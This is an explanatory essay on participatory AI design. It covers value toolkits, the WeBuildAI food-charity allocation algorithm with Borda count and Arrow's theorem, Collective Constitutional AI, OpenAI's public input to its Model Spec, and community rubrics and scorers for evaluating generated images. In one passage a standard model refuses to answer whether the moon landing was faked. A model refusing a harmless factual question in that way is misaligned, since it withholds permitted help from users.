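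Like the Value Map, traceability is useful because it lets an auditor pick a requirement and ask where it came from. But a team can follow every process and still choose convenient stakeholders or a weak requirement. ISO's 2022 edition of the same text also makes clear that the standard gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms for values such as fairness and privacy, so engineers have to find that guidance elsewhere.

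Many people look to responsible-AI toolkits for help in turning values into design requirements. These toolkits are sets of cards, worksheets or web pages that prompt developers to consider ethical questions. *Guidelines for Integrating Value Sensitive Design in Responsible AI Toolkits* (Sadek, Constantinides and colleagues, 2024) tested two of them, one from Nokia and one from MIT, in four workshops with 17 early-career AI researchers, most of them students.

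The participants matched 20 of Nokia's cards to the 13 values that value-sensitive design lists as often at stake in technology. They agreed that the cards covered only six: accountability, trust, privacy, human welfare, freedom from bias and environmental sustainability. The values left out included informed consent, calmness and courtesy. Participants had trouble with calmness and courtesy, which did not sound to them like AI ethics. One card had an instruction for developers to identify intended uses "in consultation with relevant parties". The researchers had classed it under accountability and the participants under informed consent, so the purpose of the consultation was unclear.

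The participants also used the toolkits to plan a responsible health chatbot. They found that Nokia's cards had questions but no examples or advice on what to do next. The software did not evaluate their answers, and one participant worried that someone could type anything and still receive praise. The MIT cards had examples and recommendations, but some participants found these too vague and wanted practical help, such as a program that flags problems in code. One participant's answer to "have you considered this?" was "no, and I didn't have time to".

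Participants produced more ideas with the Nokia toolkit, whichever toolkit they used first, but it had 20 cards to the MIT toolkit's seven. A more serious limitation is that everyone in the workshops was a researcher. Several said that Nokia's cards had made them think about other people's perspectives. Imagining those perspectives is easier than asking people about them but, as the surveys of benefit claimants showed, less reliable.

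### The entity trap

All these methods start by collecting values, but some philosophers doubt that values can be collected. Boenink and Kudina (2020), in *Values in responsible research and innovation*, warn of an "entity trap". Because "privacy" and "autonomy" are nouns, people assume they name stable objects that researchers can find in a treaty or get from stakeholders. Drawing on the American philosopher John Dewey, Boenink and Kudina think such words are shorthand for the results of valuing, something people do as they respond to particular situations.

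One of their examples is a person who drives to work every day. She may never have weighed comfort against sustainability, and she may have started driving because there was no bus, so an observer could be wrong to conclude that she values comfort more. If she says in a survey that she values sustainability, neither her answer nor her habit shows what she would want from a new transport app.

New technology can also change what a value means. Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, made people nearby feel watched even when it was not recording. Designers who understood privacy as control over data would have missed this problem, because the glasses were not collecting any. Van de Poel accepts that new values emerge, that old ones become relevant to a technology or gain importance, and that people revise what a value means or what it requires in practice.

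The objection applies strongly to a single survey. The Los Angeles residents were reacting to an app that nobody had used, and someone who welcomes a risk score today might feel differently when a neighbour's score appears in a house listing. The objection applies less to workshops built around concrete situations, which are closer to what Boenink and Kudina recommend. They would study how people already act, what problem each routine once solved, and how a new technology might disrupt it. They offer this as an addition to existing methods, but engineers need a fixed target at some point, and a finding that the meaning of privacy is still evolving doesn't give them one.

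The usual compromise is to design in repeated rounds. The team sets a provisional requirement, builds something, watches people use it, and then reconsiders the requirement, the norm and even the value. Ziegfeld and colleagues criticise values hierarchies for being static, and eventually want an app that works within acceptable ranges and adjusts through feedback. A traceable record also helps here, because a team that knows which value a requirement was meant to serve can tell when the requirement no longer serves it.

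In practice, later rounds are rare and may cover less. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues cite a finding by Delgado and colleagues that 85% of participatory AI projects involve stakeholders only once during development. The European Society of Cardiology describes a heart-failure project that did reach a third round of sessions, held at five clinical sites, after involving more than 200 stakeholders in its first two years. By then, patients and clinicians were commenting on a first version of the tool, particularly its visual design. *Participatory AI Justice in HCI* (Lupetti, Zaga and Cila, 2026) cites research showing that the main decisions have often been made before participation starts. Another round does little to address a change in values if only the visual design can still be changed.

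### Does the finished system work better?

Neither the wildfire study nor the heart-failure workshop tested a finished system, so neither can answer this. Hosseini and colleagues say their findings do not establish that the app would be usable, accurate or fair. The heart-failure patients produced specifications, but nobody yet knows whether a tool that met them would help patients understand their risk or get care in time.

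The gap extends beyond these two projects. Van de Poel knows of few good examples in which designers pursued several values from start to finish and someone then systematically evaluated the result. He also thinks there are no good methods yet for checking whether a design embodies its intended values.

Researchers could test whether the Value Map makes an app more useful by giving some residents an app built from it and others a conventional one, then counting how many in each group clear the brush around their homes. Measuring whether the app respects residents' privacy as they understand it is harder, and residents would need to help write that test.

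## How can conflicting judgements be combined to steer one system?

A food charity with one carload of bread can send it to only one place, even when people disagree about who needs it most. If software is going to choose, somebody has to decide how it will combine their conflicting judgements. Social choice theory, a field of economics and computer science, studies rules for doing this. Researchers usually describe each person's view as a ranking of the options, then check how a rule behaves, for example whether moving an option up someone's ranking can ever make it lose.

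### How a food charity's supporters built an algorithm

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, takes surplus food from shops and other donors, and volunteers drive it to organisations such as food pantries. In the late 2010s its dispatchers chose the recipients by hand. On a busy day each dispatcher handled more than 100 donations, and they tended to pick organisations they had used recently, so 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to help but was unsure how to weigh need against distance. Many donors are in wealthier areas, so sending food to the nearest organisation saves volunteers time but may not reach the poorest people.

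Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, spent a year helping people connected with the charity to settle this trade-off. The 23 participants came from four groups: the charity's staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. Each of them built a model of their own priorities, in up to three steps:

1. **Comparing pairs.** Participants saw 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary organisations and chose which one should get a donation. Eight factors described each case, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program then estimated how much weight the participant gave each factor. An organisation's score is the sum of its factors, each multiplied by its weight.
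2. **Writing rules.** Participants assigned points to the same factors by hand.
3. **Choosing a model.** Participants saw graphs of both models, and the cases on which they disagreed, without knowing which was which. They picked the one closer to their beliefs.

Fifteen people finished all three steps. Ten chose the model that the program had learned from their comparisons, and five chose their own rules.

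The two methods sometimes drew out different values from the same person. Lee and colleagues describe a member of staff whose written rules favoured poor areas, but whose comparisons favoured short journeys because the pairs reminded her of daily operations. She chose the model based on her comparisons. A man from a recipient organisation chose his written rules because he thought policy should follow from principles and not from case-by-case reactions. Yet his rules predicted only 76% of his answers to new comparisons, against 90% for the learned model. It isn't obvious which model represents him better, and choosing between them affects the result even before voting begins.

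When a donation comes in, each participant's model ranks all the organisations that could take it. The algorithm combines the rankings and shows a dispatcher the top twelve, along with how each group ranked them on average. The dispatcher makes the final choice.

### Borda count and the choice of weights

The algorithm combines the rankings by Borda count. If there are *m* options, each voter gives *m* − *k* points to the option in position *k*, and the option with the most points wins. With three options, a first place is worth 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0.

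Suppose organisations X, Y and Z could all take the bread, and three groups rank them as follows:

| Group | Ranking | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | X, Y, Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Volunteers | X, Z, Y | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Recipients | Y, Z, X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| **Total with equal weights** | | **4** | **3** | **2** |
| **Total with recipients counted twice** | | **4** | **5** | **3** |

X wins if the groups count equally, and Y wins if recipients count twice, even though the rankings are the same. Y overtakes X once recipients count for more than one and a half times as much as each other group. The charity can't work out from the rankings whether recipients should count for that much, so any choice of weights, including equal ones, is a value judgement.

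In *WeBuildAI*, all but one of the participants thought a group's influence should depend on its role. On average, they gave 46% of the votes to the charity's staff, 24% to recipient organisations, 19% to volunteers and 11% to donors. They favoured the staff because the staff run the service and know the whole of it. Each group's votes were split evenly among its members, so each of the three staff had about five times as much influence as each of the eight people from recipient organisations. With these weights, X would beat Y in the example by 130 points to 94.

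The people who eat the food had no votes. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients generally don't know how the food reaches them and the charity had no contact details for them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for their interests. The usual reasons for giving affected people more weight favour different groups here, because the charity's staff know most about the service while the clients have most at stake.

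Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, argue that people should decide such weights democratically too, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. Averaging the participants' proposals was a step in this direction. But the researchers had already chosen which groups to invite and how many people to take from each, so the average depended on their choice of whose opinions counted. This is the bootstrapping problem again, and in practice somebody has to end it by making a decision and defending it.

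### What Arrow's theorem does and does not imply

It is tempting to hope that a cleverer voting rule would avoid these difficulties. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that there is a limit to what any rule can do. When there are at least three options and two voters, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while meeting three conditions:

- If everyone ranks X above Y, the group does too.
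- The group's ordering of X and Y depends only on how people rank those two against each other, and not on where they put Z.
- There is no single person whose ranking always prevails.

Borda count breaks the second condition. When recipients count twice, Y beats X by 5 points to 4, and Z comes last. If Z closes for the day, a first place is worth 1 point and a second place nothing. X then gets 2 points from staff and volunteers combined, and Y gets 2 from recipients, so they tie. Y loses its outright win because the last-placed option was removed, although nobody has changed their mind about X and Y.

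The theorem shows only that a rule must fail for some sets of rankings, and with just two options a simple majority vote meets all three conditions. It doesn't imply that all voting rules are equally bad, that group decisions are meaningless or that one person should decide. It also applies only to rules based on rankings. The charity could instead ask people to score each organisation out of ten, though it would then have to assume that one person's 7 means the same as another's. The theorem doesn't help with the weights either. The charity still has to decide which imperfection it can accept, and Borda's is probably tolerable for allocating bread.

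Under Borda count, people can also gain by misreporting their preferences. If recipients' rankings count twice and the staff falsely rank Y last, all three organisations score 4, so Y ties instead of winning. Lee and colleagues think this is very unlikely to matter in their system, because each model takes part in many unpredictable decisions and its owner could hardly foresee which lie would help. That is plausible, but they had not tested it in real use.

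### Did the food algorithm work?

The researchers ran the finished algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the human dispatchers. The half of the organisations that received least got about 20% of the donations under the algorithm, compared with 5% under the dispatchers. On the Gini index, where 0 means that every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 means that one gets them all, inequality fell from 68 to 42. The median poverty rate in the areas that received food rose from 18.3% to 21.6%. The median driving distance fell from 6.15 miles to 5.5, although the organisation had worried that a fairer distribution would mean longer drives.

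These are good results for a simulation, in which no volunteer could decline a trip, but they can't show that participation produced them. Dispatchers worked from memory while the algorithm had a database, so an algorithm that the researchers designed alone, using the same eight factors, might have done just as well. A fairer test would have compared that algorithm with the participatory one.

The evidence about participants' attitudes is more direct. They said taking part made the algorithm seem fairer, and many came to view the charity more favourably. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty and access to food, which were her priorities. A survey of trust would have counted this as a failure, even though she had learned something true about the charity.

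### A constitution from 1,002 Americans

A chatbot answers too many different questions for people to rank the possible answers to each one, so the public has mostly been asked about general rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. The experiment built on Constitutional AI, a training method that uses a written list of principles (a "constitution") to guide a model towards some responses and away from others.

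The researchers recruited a sample of 1,002 American adults that was representative by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance it by race because the recruitment company did not track it. They also screened out people who had never heard of generative AI. Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own for others to vote on. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. To reduce duplicates and nonsense, they required everyone to vote on 30 statements before adding one.

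Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators cut the list to 275, mostly by removing duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, offensive or impossible to understand. They also removed some that a constitution could not implement, such as "The AI should report illegal activity".

A majority vote could have let a large group outvote a small one every time, so the researchers used a measure called group-aware consensus. Software sorted the participants into two groups according to how they voted, one nearly twice the size of the other. A statement's score is the estimated probability that a member of the first group agrees with it, multiplied by the estimated probability that a member of the second group does.

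For example, if 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. If 98% of the larger group and 70% of the smaller group support it, it scores only 0.69, although its overall support is slightly higher (about 88%). The cut-off was 0.723, so only the first statement would get in.

This protects a minority only if its members vote differently enough to form a group of their own. Disabled people, for instance, might be spread across both groups, and a statement most of them opposed could still score well. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, because the principles most participants chose also govern users who disagree with them.

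The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They merged similar statements and reworded each as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Then they trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one public and one standard.

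About half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The trained models differed less than one might expect:

- **Ability.** Scores were almost identical on tests of general knowledge (72.3% for the public model and 72.4% for the standard one) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%).
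- **Bias.** The public model relied less on stereotypes in all nine categories of a standard test. The gap was comparatively large for disability, which fits the public's interest in accessibility.
- **Politics.** Neither model leaned further towards one side than the other. The public model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less like those of every American political group, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion.
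- **Human ratings.** People found the two models about equally helpful. They differed by 22 points on a rating of harm, which means that one would win about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call the measure "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

The public model was also more likely to answer some contentious factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained why scientists believe the landing was real, while the standard model refused to answer.

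Because everything else about the training was the same, these differences are good evidence that the public's principles changed the model. It is less clear whether the model did what the public wanted, because the researchers had no direct test of how closely it followed its constitution. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, the public constitution favours both truth and friendliness but gives no guidance on which matters more when a truthful answer would be unfriendly. The votes couldn't provide that guidance because participants had voted on each statement separately.

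### OpenAI asks the public about its rules

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (August 2025) reported on a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant saw between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained their choices. The researchers did not ask them to read the Model Spec.

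To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, the researchers had an AI model rank the same responses by the document's rules. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. This figure may overstate their agreement with the document itself, because the model had previously been trained on data about human preferences. Disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

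The researchers used two methods to turn the disagreements into proposed changes. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted new rules and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the public's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted the rules, and an AI model checked them against participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as the importance of indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the researcher's method would be hard to use with many more participants.

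OpenAI's staff then reviewed the proposals, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting the rest. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary, one change clarified that models may write political content for a broad audience on any topic. Many participants also wanted models to tailor political content to particular people, but OpenAI did not adopt this because of the risk of mass targeting. A large share supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI deferred that proposal.

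Some of these refusals are defensible. Participants judged one conversation at a time, and somebody who sees no harm in a single tailored message might object to a campaign that sends ten million. But a company that can overrule the public whenever it finds a good reason has consulted people without sharing the decision. OpenAI also never showed participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether the company had understood them.

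The same study produced a data set that shows how much a summary can leave out. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, collected participants' criteria for a good response to each of 986 prompts, with ratings of how much each criterion mattered. The full version keeps criteria that contradict one another. For a prompt about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, for example, one criterion is that the response should avoid religious commentary, and another is that it should include relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each prompt, and it omits both of these. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short version often favours the dominant views among participants.

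Even the full version has to weight the criteria. To score a response, it multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, so a criterion rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one with the same average from a single person. Participants could not rate criteria that other participants had written, so the public's ideas started at a disadvantage to the researchers'. The formula reasonably limits the influence of one person's eccentric opinion, but it also reduces the weight of a good idea that only one person had.

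By March 2026, public input was one of several influences on the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists feedback forms, public criticism and organised efforts to gather democratic input as sources, and attributes many changes since 2024 to them. Anyone at the company can propose a change, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final text. The public can comment but has no vote at that stage.

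### Participation in one domain at a time

Some of these disagreements do not need to be settled collectively. People who want different tones from a chatbot can each choose their own, and OpenAI has suggested that it might eventually offer several sets of default behaviour to reflect different values. Personal choice is less useful when one person's chatbot affects other people, as with political persuasion.

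Another possibility is to involve people in a narrower decision. Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, argue that affected communities cannot meaningfully shape a model intended for every purpose, because participation depends on a context that such a model lacks. They propose adding a layer between the general-purpose model and particular applications, such as one hospital's chatbot. This layer would cover a whole domain, such as clinical care, financial services or journalism, and people would develop shared rules, technical tools and oversight for it.

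The middle layer limits the harms that participants have to consider, so they have something concrete to discuss. Patients and nurses could usefully debate when a medical chatbot should pass someone on to a human, whereas "be cautious" is hard to debate for all uses at once. A middle layer rule also saves effort, because many hospitals could use it without each holding its own workshops.

The argument is convincing, but a domain's rules can change only what the maker of the underlying model allows. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, developers and users can override defaults such as tone, but not the hard rules on safety. Patients and nurses also cannot change the data the model learned from. Bachmann and colleagues list earlier decisions that people might want a say in, including the training data, the labels, the objectives and whether to build the system at all. A domain layer would make participation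 more practical for hospitals, but would leave most of these decisions with the model's maker.

### Voting or deliberation

Voting scales well. A thousand people can vote in an afternoon, each vote can count equally, and anyone with the data can check the result. The charity's algorithm could also apply people's rankings to every new donation, whereas a panel could not meet 100 times a day to decide each one.

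The main limitation of voting is that people can't use it to support options that aren't on the ballot. *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?* (2020) argues that combining individual preferences is not enough for democratic control of an algorithm. Delgado and colleagues report that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people can only choose among or evaluate options that others wrote. At the food charity, the participants' models could weigh only eight factors, which the researchers had selected from earlier interviews because people mentioned them most and they had reliable data. A volunteer who knew that a pantry's fridge was broken could not include this in her model, and nobody could vote to look for donors in poorer areas instead.

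A vote also records what people want without their reasons. One person may rank Y first because its clients are poor, and another because it is on the way home, but Borda count gives Y 2 points for each ranking. In a discussion, the second person would have to give that reason in front of the first.

Deliberation can bring out these reasons and produce new options, but it lacks many of the advantages of voting. Only small groups can discuss a question properly, so most affected people have to rely on others to discuss it for them. Confident speakers may have more influence than their numbers justify, and the facilitator's summary may favour one side without anyone noticing. A different panel might also reach a different conclusion. Even when a group agrees, it may be on a sentence as vague as "give priority to need, within reason", and an engineer then has to decide how many extra miles are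 reasonable.

Many projects could sensibly use discussion to settle the options and weights, then vote on any remaining disagreement. Polis is a partial compromise because participants can add statements as well as vote on them, but they don't have to answer one another's arguments. The food charity came closer, since participants could see how other groups' models differed from their own. One staff member had assumed that volunteers cared most about short drives. When their models showed otherwise, she wondered whether she had been hearing only from those who complained.

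So far, these methods have mostly dealt with mild disagreement. Everyone at the food charity gave priority to poorer areas, and they differed mainly on how much. In the constitution experiment, the typical statement was about as divisive as one that 85% of people support and 10% oppose. OpenAI concentrated on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for later research. Lee and colleagues were unsure what would happen in a polarised community. They thought a vote might be the only way to reach a decision there, or that people might need to meet in an open forum before accepting one.

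## How can communities take part in evaluating AI?

Every evaluation of an AI system encodes values, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good result before anyone can count the good results. Take an invented example. A tenants' association wants a chatbot that answers questions about rent arrears, and it has two candidates. A general quality score averages accuracy, fluency and detail. The tenants also care about accuracy, but many of them read slowly and some have faced eviction. Their other two criteria are therefore short answers and a clear warning when someone needs a lawyer. The marks are out of ten:

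| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 9 | 8 |
| Fluency | 9 | 7 |
| Detail | 9 | 6 |
| **General score** (average of the three above) | **9.0** | **7.0** |
| Short answers | 3 | 8 |
| Warning to see a lawyer | 4 | 9 |
| **Tenants' score** (average of accuracy, short answers and warning) | **5.3** | **8.3** |

Chatbot A has the higher general score and Chatbot B has the higher tenants' score only because the criteria differ. The tenants' criteria are not better for everyone, and a law student might reasonably prefer A. But if the association relied on the general score, it would pick the worse chatbot for its own members, and the score would appear to support that choice.

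In participatory evaluation, affected people help to decide what the criteria are, what the results mean or what happens because of them.

### Supplying ratings and sharing control

People outside AI companies already do a lot of evaluation. Companies pay raters to compare a model's outputs, then train the model to produce more of what the raters preferred. This gives raters some influence, but *Reimagining Data Work*, a 2026 case study of participatory annotation, notes that they generally have little control over the process. The tenants could rate 500 answers for accuracy without getting a chance to say that the answers are too long. They might also never see the results or have any say in which chatbot the association buys.

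Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters. Under "extension", raters apply the designers' standards to cases the designers have no time for, so the designers can overrule them freely. Under "evidence", raters provide information about a fact or what a community thinks, which designers should take into account even when they disagree. Under "authority", raters settle the question, like a small legislature, and designers have reason to comply because of who the raters are. Coyne doubts that a lone rater gains this authority just by having the job, but thinks a representative group might if the designers agree to it.

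How to check ratings depends on the raters' role. Agreement between raters is a good sign if they are all trying to apply the designers' standard or identify a fact. It is the wrong test if they represent a divided population, because a unanimous group is probably a bad sample of that population. In their review of research from seven leading conferences, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) criticise the field for treating human disagreement as technical noise.

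Affected people can also take part before there is anything to rate. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* (Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues, 2024) borrows a procedure from political science that splits measurement into three steps: define the concept precisely, turn the definition into an instrument such as a rubric (a written list of scoring criteria), and apply the instrument. People who know nothing about machine learning can debate the definition, and software can then apply the resulting instrument thousands of times.

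### A rubric for canes, drums and boats

Image generators often draw assistive devices badly, and general metrics can make this worse. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*, cite research showing that common metrics often give low scores to authentic pictures of these devices and high scores to inaccurate ones, such as a picture of a braille display made of paper.

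Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics*, asked members of three communities what a "culturally appropriate" picture of an object would show:

- Ten blind or low-vision people in Britain discussed the guide cane and the braille notetaker, an electronic device for writing and reading notes in braille.
- Nine people from the Indian state of Tamil Nadu discussed the Pallanguzhi, a board game, and the Mridangam, a drum.
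- Eight people from the neighbouring state of Kerala discussed the Kasavu saree, which is white and gold, and the Chundan Vallam, a long racing boat.

In hour-long online workshops, participants looked at 10 or 16 pictures of each object, or heard descriptions of them. They judged whether each picture was fit to show the public and explained why, then listed what a good picture needs. The researchers turned these remarks into a rubric of yes-or-no criteria for each object, all of which a picture must meet to pass. A guide cane, for example, must have a straight handle, some white on its body and a tip at the bottom, and it must not look like a wooden walking stick. Participants explained that walking sticks mostly belong to sighted people.

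The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o, write rubrics for the same objects. Its saree rubric was close to the community's, but its rubric for the braille notetaker required a screen, which a blind person can't use. Its Mridangam rubric left out the black disc on each head, which gives the drum its tone.

When the researchers applied the community rubrics by hand to the 84 workshop pictures, the results matched the participants' majority view about 84% of the time. Rejecting every picture would have matched it 71% of the time, because participants disliked most of them, so the rubrics did only about 13 percentage points better. They also had an advantage because, as Johnson and colleagues acknowledge, the researchers had written them using those same judgements. A fairer test would use new pictures and new judgements. Even a perfect rubric could not match everyone, since participants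 disagreed with one another about a third of the pictures.

The rubrics omit some of what participants said. Participants disagreed about whether a cane with red tape was acceptable, so the researchers left the tape out. But red tape often signals that the user is deafblind, so the omission matters most to a minority within the community. Blind participants also consistently preferred notetakers with braille keyboards, a preference that fit their campaign for more public spending on accessible technology, but the final rubric accepts ordinary keyboards too.

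### When software applies the rubric

The researchers then generated 50 new pictures of each object and had GPT-4o score them using the rubrics. They compared its scores with those of the researcher who had run the relevant workshops. They did not compare GPT-4o's scores directly with community members' own judgements, so nobody knows how well the two match.

| Object | Pictures the researcher passed | Pictures the judge passed | Judge agreed with researcher | Agreement if the judge had rejected everything |
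|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guide cane | 40% | 44% | 84% | 60% |
| Braille notetaker | 8% | 20% | 82% | 92% |
| Pallanguzhi | 18% | 12% | 78% | 82% |
| Mridangam | 10% | 21% | 84% | 90% |
| Kasavu saree | 12% | 21% | 88% | 88% |
| Chundan Vallam | 0% | 17% | 83% | 100% |

Agreement was 78 to 88%, but for every object except the cane, a judge that rejected every picture would have agreed at least as often. Overall agreement is therefore a poor measure when most pictures are bad, and the pictures that passed are more informative. For the braille notetaker, the researcher had rejected about three quarters of the pictures that the judge passed.

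The judge was good at colours but bad at shapes and materials. Its answers matched the researcher's 98% of the time on whether a cane had white sections, but only 39% of the time on whether braille dots formed valid cells. The researcher found valid braille in 10% of the notetaker pictures, while the judge found it in 66%. A developer who used this judge's scores to train an image generator might get a lot of braille that looks convincing but is nonsense. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but someone would have to check each criterion.

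People misread rubrics too. A second researcher, who had not worked with the participants, agreed with the first on only 64% of the cane pictures. One criterion called for "sections" of white, which the second researcher took to mean at least two. The researchers also disagreed about how much decoration on the saree counted as "heavy", which participants had explained in the workshops but the rubric did not specify. Better wording would fix the first problem, but the second probably needs example pictures or another conversation with the community.

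### A scorer trained on one community's ratings

*Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026) describes a method for measuring "preferred representation", the way a community wants others to see it. The method uses no written rubric. The study worked with three disability organisations: one for people with vision impairments in Kenya, one for people of short stature in Kenya, and one for people with dwarfism in the United States.

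1. **Definition.** Each organisation had already spent about three months collecting 400 real photographs that showed its members as they wished to appear, with themes and descriptions. Thieme and colleagues report this earlier stage, for which the organisations received money under contract. In one of them, the person leading the work held a workshop with 16 people and then consulted more than 50 others around Kenya.
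2. **Ratings.** The researchers used the descriptions to generate about 300 AI images per community. The community's lead rated each from 1 (very poor) to 5 (very good).
3. **Training.** The researchers trained a separate copy of a small AI model on each lead's ratings. The result is a "community scorer", which predicts how that lead would rate a new image.
4. **Testing.** The researchers wrote 40 new prompts for each community, and the same leads rated 90 to 120 of the resulting images.

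The leads changed the design of the metric. The researchers first asked them which of two images was better, a common method, but the leads found many of these comparisons difficult and could not make them consistently. One image might portray a disabled adult like a child while another left out the disability, and both were equally bad. The leads also could not reliably separate representation from image quality, so they gave each image one overall rating.

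The study used Kendall's tau to measure agreement between the scorer and the lead. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of image pairs that the two put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A tau of 0.50 therefore means they agree on about 75% of pairs, and a tau of 0 means they agree on half, as they would by chance.

| Community | Community scorer | LLaVAScore, a general metric | Same model without the lead's ratings |
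|---|---|---|---|
| Vision impairment, Kenya | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| Short stature, Kenya | 0.35 | 0.20 | −0.06 |
| Dwarfism, United States | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.00 |

The lead's ratings clearly helped, since the same model was no better than chance without them. The scorers did better than LLaVAScore in all three communities, but the differences were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. For the Kenyan vision-impairment group, the scorer and the lead agreed on only about 61% of pairs.

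This is difficult partly because a lead's judgement can change. The lead for that group rated some images again six months later. On a different scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement between the lead's two sets of ratings was 0.54, compared with 0.24 between the scorer and the lead. The lead often gave a lower rating the second time after noticing a mistake, such as a blindfold on a blind person. A scorer trained on the first set of ratings would have learned to overlook the same mistakes.

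In a simulated filter that showed users only images scored 4 or 5, the community scorers let through 20 to 50% of the images that leads had rated bad and 69 to 90% of the good ones. This was an improvement on the untrained model, which let through nearly everything. The researchers had removed the most offensive images beforehand to spare the leads, so the scorers may not detect such images.

### What members decide under each method

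| Decision | Rubric study | Community scorers |
|---|---|---|
| What to evaluate | Researchers, including some from each community, chose six objects | Organisations chose the themes, and researchers wrote the prompts for the final test |
| What counts as good | Members suggested criteria, and researchers selected and worded them | The lead judged whole images after consulting members |
| What to do about disagreement | Researchers dropped contested criteria | The organisation negotiated its priorities before the lead rated anything |
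| What form the score takes | Researchers chose a pass or a fail | Leads' difficulties with other methods led to a single rating |
| How others may use the work | Members had no formal control | Organisations control access to their photographs |

Members had more control in the scorer study, but one person in each organisation, the lead, held most of it. The researchers cite Coyne's authority model for this, though Coyne meant a representative group. The lead's authority must instead come from the organisation and its consultations, so it is only as good as they are. Someone with a vision impairment who doesn't belong to the organisation, or who argued for a different picture and lost, has no effect on the score.

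The rubric gives members less control over the definition than the scorer does, but it makes the result easier to dispute. For example, it showed that one image generator failed on the Mridangam mainly because it added decoration, while others left out the black disc. A member who thinks decoration is fine can dispute that judgement. The scorer gives only a number, so a member could tell that the score was wrong but not why. The two methods could be combined by having an organisation's members approve a rubric and check it against their lead's ratings, though neither study tried this.

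Some researchers deliberately give participants less power. *Validating and Refining Measurements for Generative AI Evaluation Via Stakeholder Engagement* (Nguyen, Garcia-Gathright and colleagues, 2026) describes six workshops in which 23 people tested an existing definition of "erasure", roughly the ways an AI system can ignore a group or deny its needs. Participants mostly agreed with the definition but found gaps and disputed its boundaries. Nguyen and colleagues say they did not give participants full authority over the definition because they wanted one that developers could apply at scale.

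### Criteria from restorative-justice practitioners

Text is harder to evaluate than pictures of drums, because a community may object to advice that most people consider good. Restorative justice brings together people who have caused harm and people who have suffered it, to repair the harm rather than punish someone. Wang, Epps and colleagues, in *AI for Abolition?* (2025), report on work with American practitioners of restorative justice and of transformative justice, which also tries to change the conditions that led to the harm. The practitioners wanted help with tasks such as preparing agendas and reflecting after a difficult session.

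The researchers interviewed nine practitioners and drew six principles from what they said. Six of the nine then checked these principles in a group session and imagined how technology might help them mediate a conflict. The researchers turned the principles into 12 questions about a model's output. The principle "violence creates more violence", for example, led to a question about whether the output avoids words such as "punishment" and "should". Another principle, that existing rules can be obstacles, led to a question about whether the output recognises when courts or university offices would make things worse.

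Suppose a practitioner asks for help with a dispute between two students, and a chatbot replies, "You should report this to the university." That answer might get a high general quality score for being clear and cautious, but it could fail both of these questions. The high score may still be right, since a student in danger may need the university to act. The 12 questions reflect what these practitioners value, and people who have suffered harm might want to add others.

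Wang and colleagues had not yet compared any models. They planned to run each prompt ten times on several systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since replaced by newer models. Annotators would choose between two answers and rate each on the practitioners' values, and the researchers would check their judgments against those of experts in the field. The disability leads found both tasks difficult with images, so the researchers would do well to try them with practitioners first. Comparing two paragraphs of advice may be easier than comparing images.

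### Describing the setting before testing

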